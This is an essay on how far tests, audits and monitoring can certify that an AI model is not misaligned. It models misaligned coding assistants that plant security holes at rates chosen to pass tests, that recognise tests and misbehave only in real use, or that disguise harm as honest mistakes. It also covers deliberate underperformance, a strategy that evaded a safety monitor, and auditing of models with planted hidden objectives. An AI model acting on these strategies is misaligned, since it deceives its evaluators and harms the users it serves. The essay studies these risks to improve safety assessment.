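A developer can't run a billion tests before release, so researchers have tried to predict rare failures from small samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces a bad answer, instead of recording only whether it did. Two queries that both got harmless answers can have very different elicitation probabilities.

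The researchers then look at the worst queries in the sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. They found that Q(n) tends to follow a power law,

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in the sample. As an invented example, suppose the worst query in 100 produces harm with probability 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. Testing ten times as many queries has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−2, and the worst in 100,000 will produce harm one time in ten. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful answer at all.

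Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that asked Claude models for instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. The advantage was smaller on questions where no instructions in the small sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is where a forecast is most needed. On those questions, the error was 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the simpler one.

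The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and the new queries came from the same source as the old ones. Real users may ask for things that no tester thought of. The method also needs the sample to contain some sign of the failure. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain code word, ordinary queries may all have elicitation probabilities near zero, and the worst ten would not reveal it. So the method works better for tendencies that strengthen gradually from one query to the next than for the hidden triggers that worry certifiers most.

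Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to estimate the probabilities. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. To use fewer samples, they altered the model's internal calculations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for how much more probable the alteration had made each answer. This gave similar estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

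*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model before release by running it on past conversations with real users. For several GPT-5 models, this predicted rates of misbehaviour after release much better than OpenAI's usual tests did. But according to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. So it would miss a one-in-a-million failure, which a popular model would still produce every day.

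### Why institutions survive a few bad employees

An organisation with ten spies among 10,000 people also has 9,990 loyal employees, some of whom may notice what the spies are doing. Suppose a spy works closely with five colleagues, and each has a 10% chance of noticing something and reporting it. The chance that at least one reports the spy is 41% if all five are loyal, and presumably zero if all five are spies too.

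Organisations also divide duties so that one dishonest person can't do much alone. A bank may have one clerk enter a large payment and another approve it. If each clerk has an independent 0.1% chance of being corrupt, both are corrupt one time in a million. If the bank instead gives both jobs to instances of one model that has the same 0.1% chance of being corrupt, and the instances fully share a disposition, both are corrupt one time in 1,000. Adding a third instance would not reduce that risk.

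A fault in one person is only weak evidence of a fault in a colleague, because they grew up in different families and have different loyalties. They are not fully independent, since they may be friends, fear the same manager or have learned the same bad habits, but an honest colleague can still check a dishonest one. Copies of a model can provide some of the same protection when a fault depends on context, because an instance that hasn't met the trigger may behave honestly and check one that has. This protection is weakest when the fault appears across contexts or when every instance meets the trigger at the same time.

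### The Ariane 501 failure

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. It carried two units for measuring its position and movement, with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over if the other failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that the same software error shut down both. A program in each unit had to store a number related to the rocket's sideways speed in a space too small for it. The back-up shut down first. The active unit followed less than a tenth of a second later and sent out an error message, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket veered off course and broke apart.

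The designers had mainly prepared for random hardware faults, which a second unit protects against very well. If each unit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, both will fail in only one flight in a million. But the second unit gave no protection against a design error in the software that both units shared. The Inquiry Board noted that the software had switched off two healthy units.

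The software also had a good record. It came almost unchanged from the Ariane 4, whose slower sideways movement early in flight never produced too large a number. Nobody had tested the units with the Ariane 5's flight path, and the Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault. The continuity argument for AI models has the same weakness, because a clean record covers only the conditions in which people used the earlier model.

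The rocket is an extreme case because both units received nearly the same data at nearly the same moment. The closest parallel for a model is a trigger that reaches every instance at once, such as a changed setting in a shared tool.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

If copies fail together, an organisation might try to recover some independence by using models from different companies. Software engineers have long tried something similar by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers write the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if the failures had been independent.

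In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages, using models from several developers. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake in geometry. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three, but much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program that accounted for more than half of all the failures.

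Language models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. In a second set, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

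Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that allows for the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree 70% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, their similarity is 0.4. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Models that marked other models' answers also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and this held after allowing for the accuracy of the answers.

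These studies used models that are now old, but later work supports the same conclusion. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the formula for effective sample size gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

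Kohli estimated that ten human judges were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which is the closest these studies come to measuring how much more independent human colleagues are. But the comparison favors people because the study counted the most popular human answer as correct, which makes it hard for most people to be wrong together.

Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 maths problems and found that all of them were wrong on the same 5.2% of problems. The correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. The 5.2% represents just 17 problems, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

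How much does a different model help, then? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a false claim with probability p and their errors have correlation r, then

chance that both accept it = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in one version of the test, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, the rate rose slightly. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than family when choosing a second model to check the first.

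That conclusion depends on mistakes being common. If p is 20% and r is 0.3, both models accept 8.8% of false claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. If p is 0.1%, the chance that both fail is about 1 in 3,300 with the same correlation, compared with one in a million if their errors were independent. When failures are rare, nearly all joint failures come from the correlation. A correlation of 0.3 is still much better than the correlation of 1 assumed for copies, where the chance of a joint failure would be 1 in 1,000.

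All these studies measure mistakes on questions with known answers. Two models may both misread a hard question without sharing any tendency to act against their users, so the figures don't directly apply to misalignment. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that models from different companies would fail independently.

### Finding and correcting a shared flaw

Sharing a disposition also has an advantage, because a developer that finds a flaw in the weights has found it in every copy. By contrast, an agency that catches one spy still has about ten others to find, on average.

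Running many copies also makes a shared flaw easier to find. A spy with a 0.1% chance of being caught each day would last almost three years on average. If 10,000 misaligned instances each ran the same risk independently, at least one would almost certainly be caught on the first day. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports, somewhat encouragingly, that security researchers found most of the documented vulnerabilities before anyone exploited them at scale.

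This works only if the flaw becomes visible before it does serious damage and someone is looking in the right place. Nobody at Anthropic was looking in the right place when its models had unintended internet access. If all copies hide a flaw in the same way, their chances of being caught are not independent either, and 10,000 instances may escape notice as easily as one.

Correcting identical copies is also simpler than correcting a workforce, where managers have to deal with each person separately. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* first recommends switching off the faulty function immediately after lift-off. That one software change would protect both units on every later flight. A developer can likewise replace the weights on all the machines it controls, though a mistake in the replacement would also reach every copy. It can't do this for weights it has published, because people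 who downloaded them can keep running the old version.

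## What does it mean when the model passes?

Because one certificate covers every copy of a model, a developer will want the model to pass more than one test before certifying it. An evaluator can easily test a thousand fresh instances of a model, whereas an agency can't give the same physicist a thousand polygraphs. The strength of the evidence from a thousand passes depends on what a misaligned model would have done in the same tests.

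### A thousand clean tests

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses an imaginary coding assistant. The company that built it runs 1,000 tests and deploys it only if it writes secure code in all of them. Customers then use it 10,000 times. The prior probability of misalignment is 50%. An aligned model always writes secure code, while a misaligned one prefers to put security holes in customers' programs.

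In the simplest version, a misaligned model plants a hole in 1% of tasks, whether they are tests or real work. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. The prior odds were even, so the odds of misalignment after it passes them all are about 1 to 23,000.

This result depends heavily on the 1%. A model that planted a hole in one task in 10,000 would pass 90% of the time, and a clean record would lower the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 47.5%.

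In the second version, the model chooses its own rate with the tests in mind. It can't tell a test from a real task and doesn't remember earlier tasks, so it has to use the same rate p for both. It gains one point for each hole in a customer's program and nothing otherwise. Its best p is the one that maximises

(1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000 × p

The first factor is the chance of passing every test, and the rest is the average number of holes after deployment. A higher p means more holes if the company deploys the model, but a lower chance that it will. The product is largest at p = 1/1,001, where the model passes 37% of the time. An aligned model always passes, so the likelihood ratio is 0.37, and the probability of misalignment after a clean record is 0.37 / 1.37, or 27%.

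In the third version, the misaligned model always distinguishes tests from real use. It writes secure code in every test and plants a vulnerability in every real program. Aligned and misaligned models then pass equally often, so a pass leaves the probability of misalignment at 50%.

| How a misaligned model behaves | Chance that it passes | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Average holes in 10,000 uses, if misaligned |
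|---|---|---|---|
| Plants holes at a fixed 1% rate | 1 in 23,000 | 0.004% | 100 |
| Chooses its rate, can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

In the second version, more tests would hardly change the 27%. With 10,000 tests, the model would lower its rate to 1 in 10,001 and still pass 37% of the time, but it would plant only one hole on average after deployment. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) calls this the disciplining effect of tests, and calls catching misaligned models the screening effect. A certifier who looks only at the probability of misalignment would miss the disciplining effect.

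The 37% also rests on the delicate assumption that the model doesn't care whether it does honest work for customers or stays undeployed. Chen and colleagues instead assume that it would rather stay undeployed. If the model lost just a hundredth of a point for each honest program, its best rate would rise to 1.1%, and it would pass only about one time in 57,000. If it gained a hundredth of a point instead, it would plant no holes at all, in tests or afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues warn readers not to treat results about such a simple model as results about reality. The 27% illustrates how much a model's strategy can matter, but it isn't suitable as an estimate for an actual product.

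### When a model can sometimes tell

A real model could probably recognise some tests and some real tasks, but not all. Kovařík and colleagues describe a version in which each task either contains conclusive proof that it is a test or that it is real, or reveals nothing. A misaligned model behaves well when it has proof of a test and misbehaves when it has proof of real use. Without proof, its behaviour depends on whether proof tends to appear in tests or in real use.

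If real tasks often contain proof that they are real, the absence of proof suggests a test. A misaligned model can then write secure code whenever it is in doubt and insecure code only when it knows the task is real. It passes every test, so a clean record is no evidence of alignment, however many tests are run. If only tests contain proof of what they are, the absence of proof suggests real use. The model may then write insecure code on doubtful tasks, and some of those will be tests that catch it.

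Proof of real use doesn't have to be common for waiting to pay. Suppose that a share Q of real tasks contain such proof and no tests give themselves away. With the same payoffs as before, the model maximises

(1 − p)^1,000 × (Q + (1 − Q) × p)

where p is now its rate of misbehaviour in doubtful cases. The best p is zero once Q reaches 1 in 1,001, so a single revealing task in about 1,000 is enough. With 10,000 tests, one in about 10,000 would be enough, because more tests make it riskier to misbehave when in doubt. Extra tests can therefore make a misaligned model more patient instead of exposing it.

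Chen and colleagues are more hopeful about clues that are informative but not conclusive. They find that with enough tests an evaluator can still screen out misaligned models almost perfectly. This seems to be because an inconclusive clue sometimes turns up in tests too, so a model that acts on it will eventually misbehave in front of an evaluator. If a test is unrealistic enough for the model to recognise, only that test is wasted. A feature of real use that no test can reproduce is worse, because it lets the model misbehave without being caught, however many tests there are.

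These calculations also assume that a model doesn't remember its tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) likewise describes testing in simulated environments as depending on the model being unable to tell them from the real world. It is more natural to assume that an AI model forgets than that an employee does, but the assumption is less safe for instances with a memory file.

Finally, an evaluator may not recognise misbehaviour. Kovařík and colleagues give the model a third option, to do whatever harm it can without risk of detection. In the coding example, it might introduce a weakness that looks like an honest mistake. A misaligned model with this option never simply does good work, so a pass rules out only the kinds of harm the evaluator can recognise, even when the tests are perfectly realistic.

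### The limit on repeated tests

The coding example is a special case of a general limit. Let q be the probability that a model would pass every available test, given that it is misaligned. Suppose that each test independently catches any other misaligned model with probability s, and that aligned models always pass. After n passes, the likelihood ratio is

q + (1 − q) × (1 − s)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as the tests accumulate, but the first doesn't change, so the posterior odds can't fall below the prior odds multiplied by q. If the prior is 5%, the prior odds are 1 to 19. With q = 0.2, the posterior odds can't fall below 1 to 95, a probability of just over 1%. The table compares this case with q = 0, using tests that catch 80% of the models they can catch.

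| Clean tests | Probability of misalignment if q = 0 | Probability of misalignment if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.04% | 1.86% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 1.21% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 1.07% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 1.04% |

After the third test, the developer in the right-hand column gains almost nothing by repeating the test. To get from a 5% prior to a 0.1% posterior, the developer would need tests that no more than about 2% of misaligned models could always pass. In Mayo's terms, the severity of the whole set of tests can't exceed 1 − q.

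False alarms can make a long clean record even less reassuring. Suppose that an aligned model wrongly fails each test 16% of the time, the rate at which loyal employees fail a polygraph with the strictest cutoff, and that these errors are independent. It would pass ten tests in a row only 17% of the time. If a fifth of misaligned models always pass, a perfect record is slightly more probable for a misaligned model than for an aligned one, and it raises the probability of misalignment from 5% to 5.7%. In practice, a model that passes a test once will often pass it again, so the effect would be weaker, but evaluators should still be cautious about a perfect score on tests that aligned models often fail.

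### Do different kinds of test help?

A developer can try to lower q by using tests that work in different ways, such as putting the model through simulated jobs and inspecting its internal calculations. Suppose that 20% of misaligned models would always pass the simulated jobs and 30% would always pass the inspection. If passing one is independent of passing the other, 6% would always pass both, and the limit for a 5% prior falls from 1% to 0.3%. If every misaligned model that always passes the simulated jobs also always passes the inspection, the limit stays at 1%.

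*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example, about safety techniques in general. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion cases. But if they share every failure, all ten would fail together in 10% of cases, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be better than all ten.

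Dung and Mai checked seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven conditions in which they might fail, such as a sudden jump in capability. They tentatively concluded that many of the methods share failure conditions, though with notable differences. Their analysis is theoretical and covers alignment methods rather than tests, so it provides no figure for q. It does suggest that when choosing the next test, a mediocre one that fails for different reasons than the tests already in use can be worth more than a better one that shares their weaknesses.

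Inspecting a model's internal calculations may provide stronger evidence than testing its behaviour, because good behaviour alone may not be enough to pass. Kovařík and colleagues think such inspections may be harder for a model to game than ordinary tests, but they caution that an advanced model might know about the inspection and try to make it less informative.

### Software that might have no faults

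Safety engineers similarly have to judge from a clean test record whether ordinary software will run for years without a dangerous failure. The usual statistical approach assumes that the software has some failure rate and uses tests to put an upper limit on it. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, show how low that limit must be for products in wide use. They consider a critical system in a million cars, each making 300 trips a year for ten years. Even if the system fails only once in a billion trips, the chance that no car has a failure in those ten years is about 5%.

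Bertolino and Strigini suggest also estimating the probability that the program has no relevant fault at all. A program without faults can't fail however long it runs, so this probability is a lower limit on the chance that the program never fails in its lifetime. They also criticise methods that make the base-rate mistake by deriving confidence in a program from its tests while ignoring how often programs are faulty.

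Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call such a program "possibly perfect". The idea came partly from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two reactor shutdown systems. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no errors. The backup was so simple that someone might reasonably assign a high probability to it having no design faults.

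"Perfect" here means only that the program will never have a critical failure, though it may have lesser faults such as an ugly display. "Not misaligned" is a similar claim, since an aligned model can make honest mistakes. Kovařík and colleagues give a 50% probability that a coding assistant is aligned, so theirs is a possible-perfection prior. Under a prior that gives perfection no probability, every model misbehaves at some rate, and only how low that rate is remains uncertain.

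A clean record favours perfection because each success is slight evidence against every failure rate above zero but not against a rate of exactly zero. Suppose an assessor gives a 50% probability to no fault, 25% to a fault that causes a failure once in 100 uses and 25% to one that causes a failure once in 10,000. After 1,000 clean tests, the first kind of fault is almost ruled out and the probability of no fault has risen to 69%. After 50,000 it is 99.7%, though a single failure would reduce it to zero. Littlewood and Rushby say that as failure-free experience grows, people should increasingly attribute it to perfection rather than to a tiny failure rate.

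The 99.7% depends on the two failure rates in the example, which an assessor could hardly justify. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, remove the need for them. The assessor has to defend only P, the probability of no fault, and then assumes the worst about everything else. They prove that in the worst case all the remaining probability lies on a single failure rate f. After n clean tests, the chance of m more uses without a failure is then

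[P + (1 − P) × (1 − f)^(n + m)] / [P + (1 − P) × (1 − f)^n]

The assessor tries every value of f and uses the lowest result. With P at 50%, the guaranteed chances are as follows:

| Future uses for each clean test | Guaranteed chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50.2% |

A clean test record supports a fairly confident prediction about as many further uses as there were tests. A developer that runs 1,000 tests before a million uses learns almost nothing from them beyond its prior, unless it knows more about how often a faulty model would fail.

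A prior that looks pessimistic can lead to an overconfident conclusion. If assessors assume that any faulty program fails nearly every time, one clean test is enough to convince them that the program is perfect. An evaluator who assumes that every misaligned model is blatantly malicious will likewise find a pass far too reassuring. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make the general point that whether a prior is cautious depends on the evidence and the claim. They extend the method to assessors who can give probabilities for several ranges of the failure rate.

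These methods only partly apply to AI models. Bertolino and Strigini thought a probability of perfection above 90% was plausible for very simple programs, or where a mathematical proof ruled out a particular kind of failure. A large AI model is not simple, and nobody has such a proof about its dispositions. A developer therefore has to support P with the indirect evidence that goes into any prior for a single model.

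The tests also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Rushby require that each kind of demand come up as often in testing as in operation, and that testers can reliably tell whether the program handled it correctly. The formula also treats successive uses as independent, and Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. An ordinary program usually does the same thing with the same input whether or not it is being tested, but some Volkswagen diesel cars switched to a low-emission mode when their software detected an emissions test. Their clean laboratory results were therefore no evidence that they were clean on the road. Similarly, passing tests would be no evidence against the possibility that a model is misaligned and recognises when it is being tested.

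### How often do audits miss a planted fault?

In software engineering, Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, use "testability" to mean roughly the probability that a faulty program fails under test. The equivalent for AI models is the probability that a misaligned model fails its tests. Researchers try to estimate it by testing model organisms, whose faults they already know.

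By April 2026, Anthropic had tested its auditing methods on model organisms in four exercises. The audits succeeded in the first three and failed in the fourth, which used the model that put flaws into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. If the four exercises were random draws from all misaligned models, the 95% confidence interval for the share that audits miss would run from less than 1% to 81%. With a 5% prior, the lowest probability of misalignment that repeated audits could reach would then be somewhere between 0.03% and 4%, and four cases are too few to narrow that range.

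They also weren't random draws, and Anthropic's auditing research shows how much an audit's result depends on the planted fault. The first study, from 2025, used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. According to *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted faults for comparing auditing methods, three of the four teams of investigators found the objective. Anthropic describes this study as its only major exercise in which researchers worked extensively to make the fault hard to find.

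Later work mostly used easier targets or narrower questions:

- An automated auditor looked for odd behaviours that researchers had produced in Claude Sonnet 3.5 through written instructions. It found 7 out of 10. One of the three it missed was a tendency to do research badly on purpose, which can look like ordinary lack of skill.
- Researchers trained four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 to be subtly misaligned, using realistic variants of Anthropic's normal training. The automated auditor rated all four as less aligned than the models used for comparison. A brief human review found serious deception in all four, but it also found milder problems in the comparison models.
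- Researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to undermine Anthropic, but did not explicitly train them to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and correctly cleared two harmless models.

The perfect score in the last of these is encouraging about models that conceal little, but it is weak evidence about a model that conceals a lot. *AuditBench* similarly criticizes model organisms that confess when asked, because they are trivially easy to detect and poor substitutes for concealed misalignment. It therefore trains its models to resist direct questions and varies how strongly they do so. It also cites an earlier study in which investigators who could observe only the models' inputs and outputs failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

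Even among faults of one general type, the way researchers make a model organism affects how easily an audit catches its fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models for clinical tasks with planted biases about race, gender or age. An auditing agent tried to work out each model's bias, and it succeeded more often with models that put their bias into words more often (a correlation of 0.79). The researchers also tried three tools for examining the models' internal calculations. All three helped the auditor with the racial biases, but one made it less successful with the age biases. A detection rate from model organisms therefore depends on how the organisms were made as well as on the audit.

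Misalignment that arises by accident may differ from all of these. Nobody chooses it for an experiment, so it could be something that no auditor has thought of. It also has to survive the developer's normal training and checks, which remove the faults that are easiest to see. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 possible models are misaligned and that 20 of those 100 would pass every test. The prior is 5% and q is 20%. If checks during training remove 60 of the 80 detectable ones, 40 misaligned models remain among 1,940. The prior falls to about 2%, but q rises to 50%. With or without those checks, 20 misaligned models and 1,900 sound ones pass every test, so the final probability of misalignment is 1.04%.

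The prior odds that the model is misaligned in a way the tests can't catch, rather than sound, therefore set the limit. Careful training lowers this limit only by preventing that kind of misalignment. A developer would count the same success twice if it used its checks during training to justify a low prior, then combined that prior with a low q measured on model organisms that those checks hadn't filtered.

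### Can models tell tests from real use?

One reason a misaligned model might pass every test is evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured this ability in four models that were current in late 2025 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It built simulations in which a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. Another model played the user and produced the results of any tools. The institute could compare these simulations with records of its own staff's real work with a coding assistant.

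The researchers first simulated ordinary tasks their staff had done. They showed a model one real and one simulated record and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the simulated record came from one of the sabotage scenarios, the models distinguished it from ordinary work with high accuracy. They often pointed out that the situation was unusually sensitive.

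Souly and colleagues therefore separate clues in the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from clues in the task itself. Better simulation can remove the first kind. The second may be unavoidable, because developers want to test high-stakes situations that models rarely encounter in real use. Such a test can still be useful if the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, since the model would then have reason to behave well in both places. But evaluators would be relying on a suspicion that may disappear once such work becomes routine.

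The researchers also counted how often models said, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 17% of cases when it reasoned in writing first and 13% when it didn't. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 36% and 27%. Models that mentioned a test didn't necessarily act differently, and they often went on to treat the situation as real. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

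Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but all those in the sample that people reviewed were false alarms. They call this initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage research, but add that a model might do it only when highly confident that nobody would catch it, or in response to some trigger they didn't test. They also expect more capable models to recognise such tests more easily, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than these four.

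Anthropic tried a more direct check on Claude Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test and looking for changes in behaviour. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist misuse, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. This is some evidence that the model wasn't behaving well in those areas just because it thought it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose a model that was pretending, and it didn't use the method in its most realistic audits.

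### Evidence from monitored use

Anthropic's main answer to evaluation awareness is to have its staff use the model for real work before a wider release, while automated monitors and human reviewers look for bad behaviour. Anthropic calls the resulting evidence "inherently immune" to evaluation awareness because the work is real.

In the mixed case, monitored use can provide evidence that tests cannot. The model that misbehaves only when it finds proof of real use, which it does in one task in 1,000, would pass any number of tests but misbehave about ten times in 10,000 monitored tasks. If monitors independently caught each attempt 70% of the time, the chance that they would miss every attempt would be less than 0.1%. A clean record would then lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 0.1%. However, any misbehaviour during monitored use would be real, so a developer should gather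 this evidence where it can still undo the damage.

The monitors' errors are probably not independent. Anthropic's current monitor flagged every transcript in one set of artificial examples of dangerous behaviour. But when a METR researcher attacked the system, their best strategy escaped the monitor almost every time. A model that used such a strategy could repeat it without being much more likely to get caught. Anthropic thinks, however, that Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit the known weaknesses reliably.

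"Immune" is also too strong if the model is concerned about being watched rather than tested. A model that knows the work is real but suspects it is being monitored may still wait to misbehave. Anthropic also notes that its staff's ordinary work is less varied and less hostile than its tests, so it relies on audits for strange or extreme situations. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, since tests can cover rare situations and monitored work is hard to fake, but neither covers a rare situation that the model correctly recognises as real and unobserved.

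These weaknesses explain why some researchers give passes a limited role. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) divide the risk from scheming into the probability that a model is able to scheme, the probability that it will if it can, and the probability of an unacceptable outcome if it does. A pass in an alignment test lowers the second. They thought the science behind arguments from alignment tests was too immature to make them the core of a safety case, so they used them only to support arguments that the model was incapable of scheming or of doing unacceptable harm, or that other safeguards would stop it. Arguments from incapacity become harder to make as models become more capable, so safety cases depend more on the safeguards and on alignment itself.

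### What a pass covers

A pass is evidence about the tested weights, and so about every exact copy, but only indirectly about a fine-tuned version. How far the evidence extends to new kinds of work depends on what the certifier claims. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 programming tasks, its rate of misbehaviour on similar tasks is probably low, but the result gives no comparable limit for when it negotiates contracts. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a claim of no faults at all extends further, because it holds wherever the program faces the same range of demands, however often each comes up. A certifier would like to make that stronger claim about a model's disposition, but passes mainly support the weaker claim that the model rarely misbehaves in familiar conditions.

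Anthropic's audit missed a model organism with a planted fault. Anthropic says that such a model would have done no harm through that fault in the company's internal use at the time, because nothing in that use triggered the fault. A new tool or a new way of running the model could have changed that without altering the weights. So a company that gives a certified model a lasting memory, new tools or a different kind of work needs to test it again under those conditions.

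## What does it mean when the model fails?

When a trait is rare, most of the people a test flags don't have it. In the polygraph example, the agency flagged 200 loyal employees for every spy it caught. If a model has the same 0.1% prior of being misaligned and fails an equally good test, the chance that it is misaligned is still only about 0.5%. But the agency wrongly flagged 1,598 people while thousands of their colleagues kept working. A developer has only one model to release or hold back, so a false alarm stops the whole deployment.

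### When to withhold a model that is probably sound

Let P be the probability of misalignment after the test, B the benefit lost by withholding a sound model, and L the loss from deploying a misaligned one. On average, deployment gains (1 − P) × B and loses P × L. Withholding the model does neither, so it is the better choice when P × L is larger than (1 − P) × B, which rearranges to

P > B / (B + L)

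If L is 500 times B, the threshold is 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. At a posterior of 0.5%, deployment would gain 0.995B and lose 2.5B on average. The developer should withhold the model, even though the odds are 199 to 1 that nothing is wrong with it.

| L as a multiple of B | Threshold | After a fail (0.5%) | After a pass (0.024%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | Deploy | Deploy |
| 100 | 1% | Deploy | Deploy |
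| 500 | 0.2% | Withhold | Deploy |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | Withhold | Withhold |

The result makes a difference only in the third row. For a developer in that position, the test matters only if the prior is between about 0.04% and 0.8%. Below that range, the risk is under the threshold even after a fail, and above it, the risk is too high even after a pass.

Within the range, the test is worth running even though nearly every fail is a false alarm. With a 0.1% prior, releasing the model untested is worth 0.999B − 0.5B, or about 0.5B. Releasing it only if it passes is worth about 0.74B, because the test removes four fifths of the expected loss and only 16% of the expected benefit. But the same test reduces the number of correct decisions, as it did in the agency.

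Deployment size alone doesn't change the threshold. If running 10,000 instances multiplies both B and L by 10,000, their ratio stays the same. The threshold falls when harm grows faster than benefit, as it did when too many clinics lost their appointment systems at once. It also falls when users have a good alternative, because B is then only the new model's advantage over the one they already have. A developer that pauses for two weeks to investigate loses only two weeks of benefit, so it should be willing to pause at a much lower probability than it would need to abandon the model.

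L is very hard to estimate, and the National Research Council distrusted this sort of calculation even for polygraphs. The rule is still useful for showing what a developer assumes when it releases a model. A developer that releases a model with a 0.5% posterior probability of misalignment is treating the loss from a misaligned model as less than 199 times the benefit from a sound one.

### When the failed test is the misconduct

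A polygraph used to screen for espionage records only indirect signs, such as heartbeat and sweat, and a personality questionnaire can only predict whether someone will steal. Evaluators of an AI model can instead build a situation in which the model could do what they fear, and see whether it does. If the model plants malicious code in a program it was supposed to repair, the evaluators have observed an instance of the misconduct itself.

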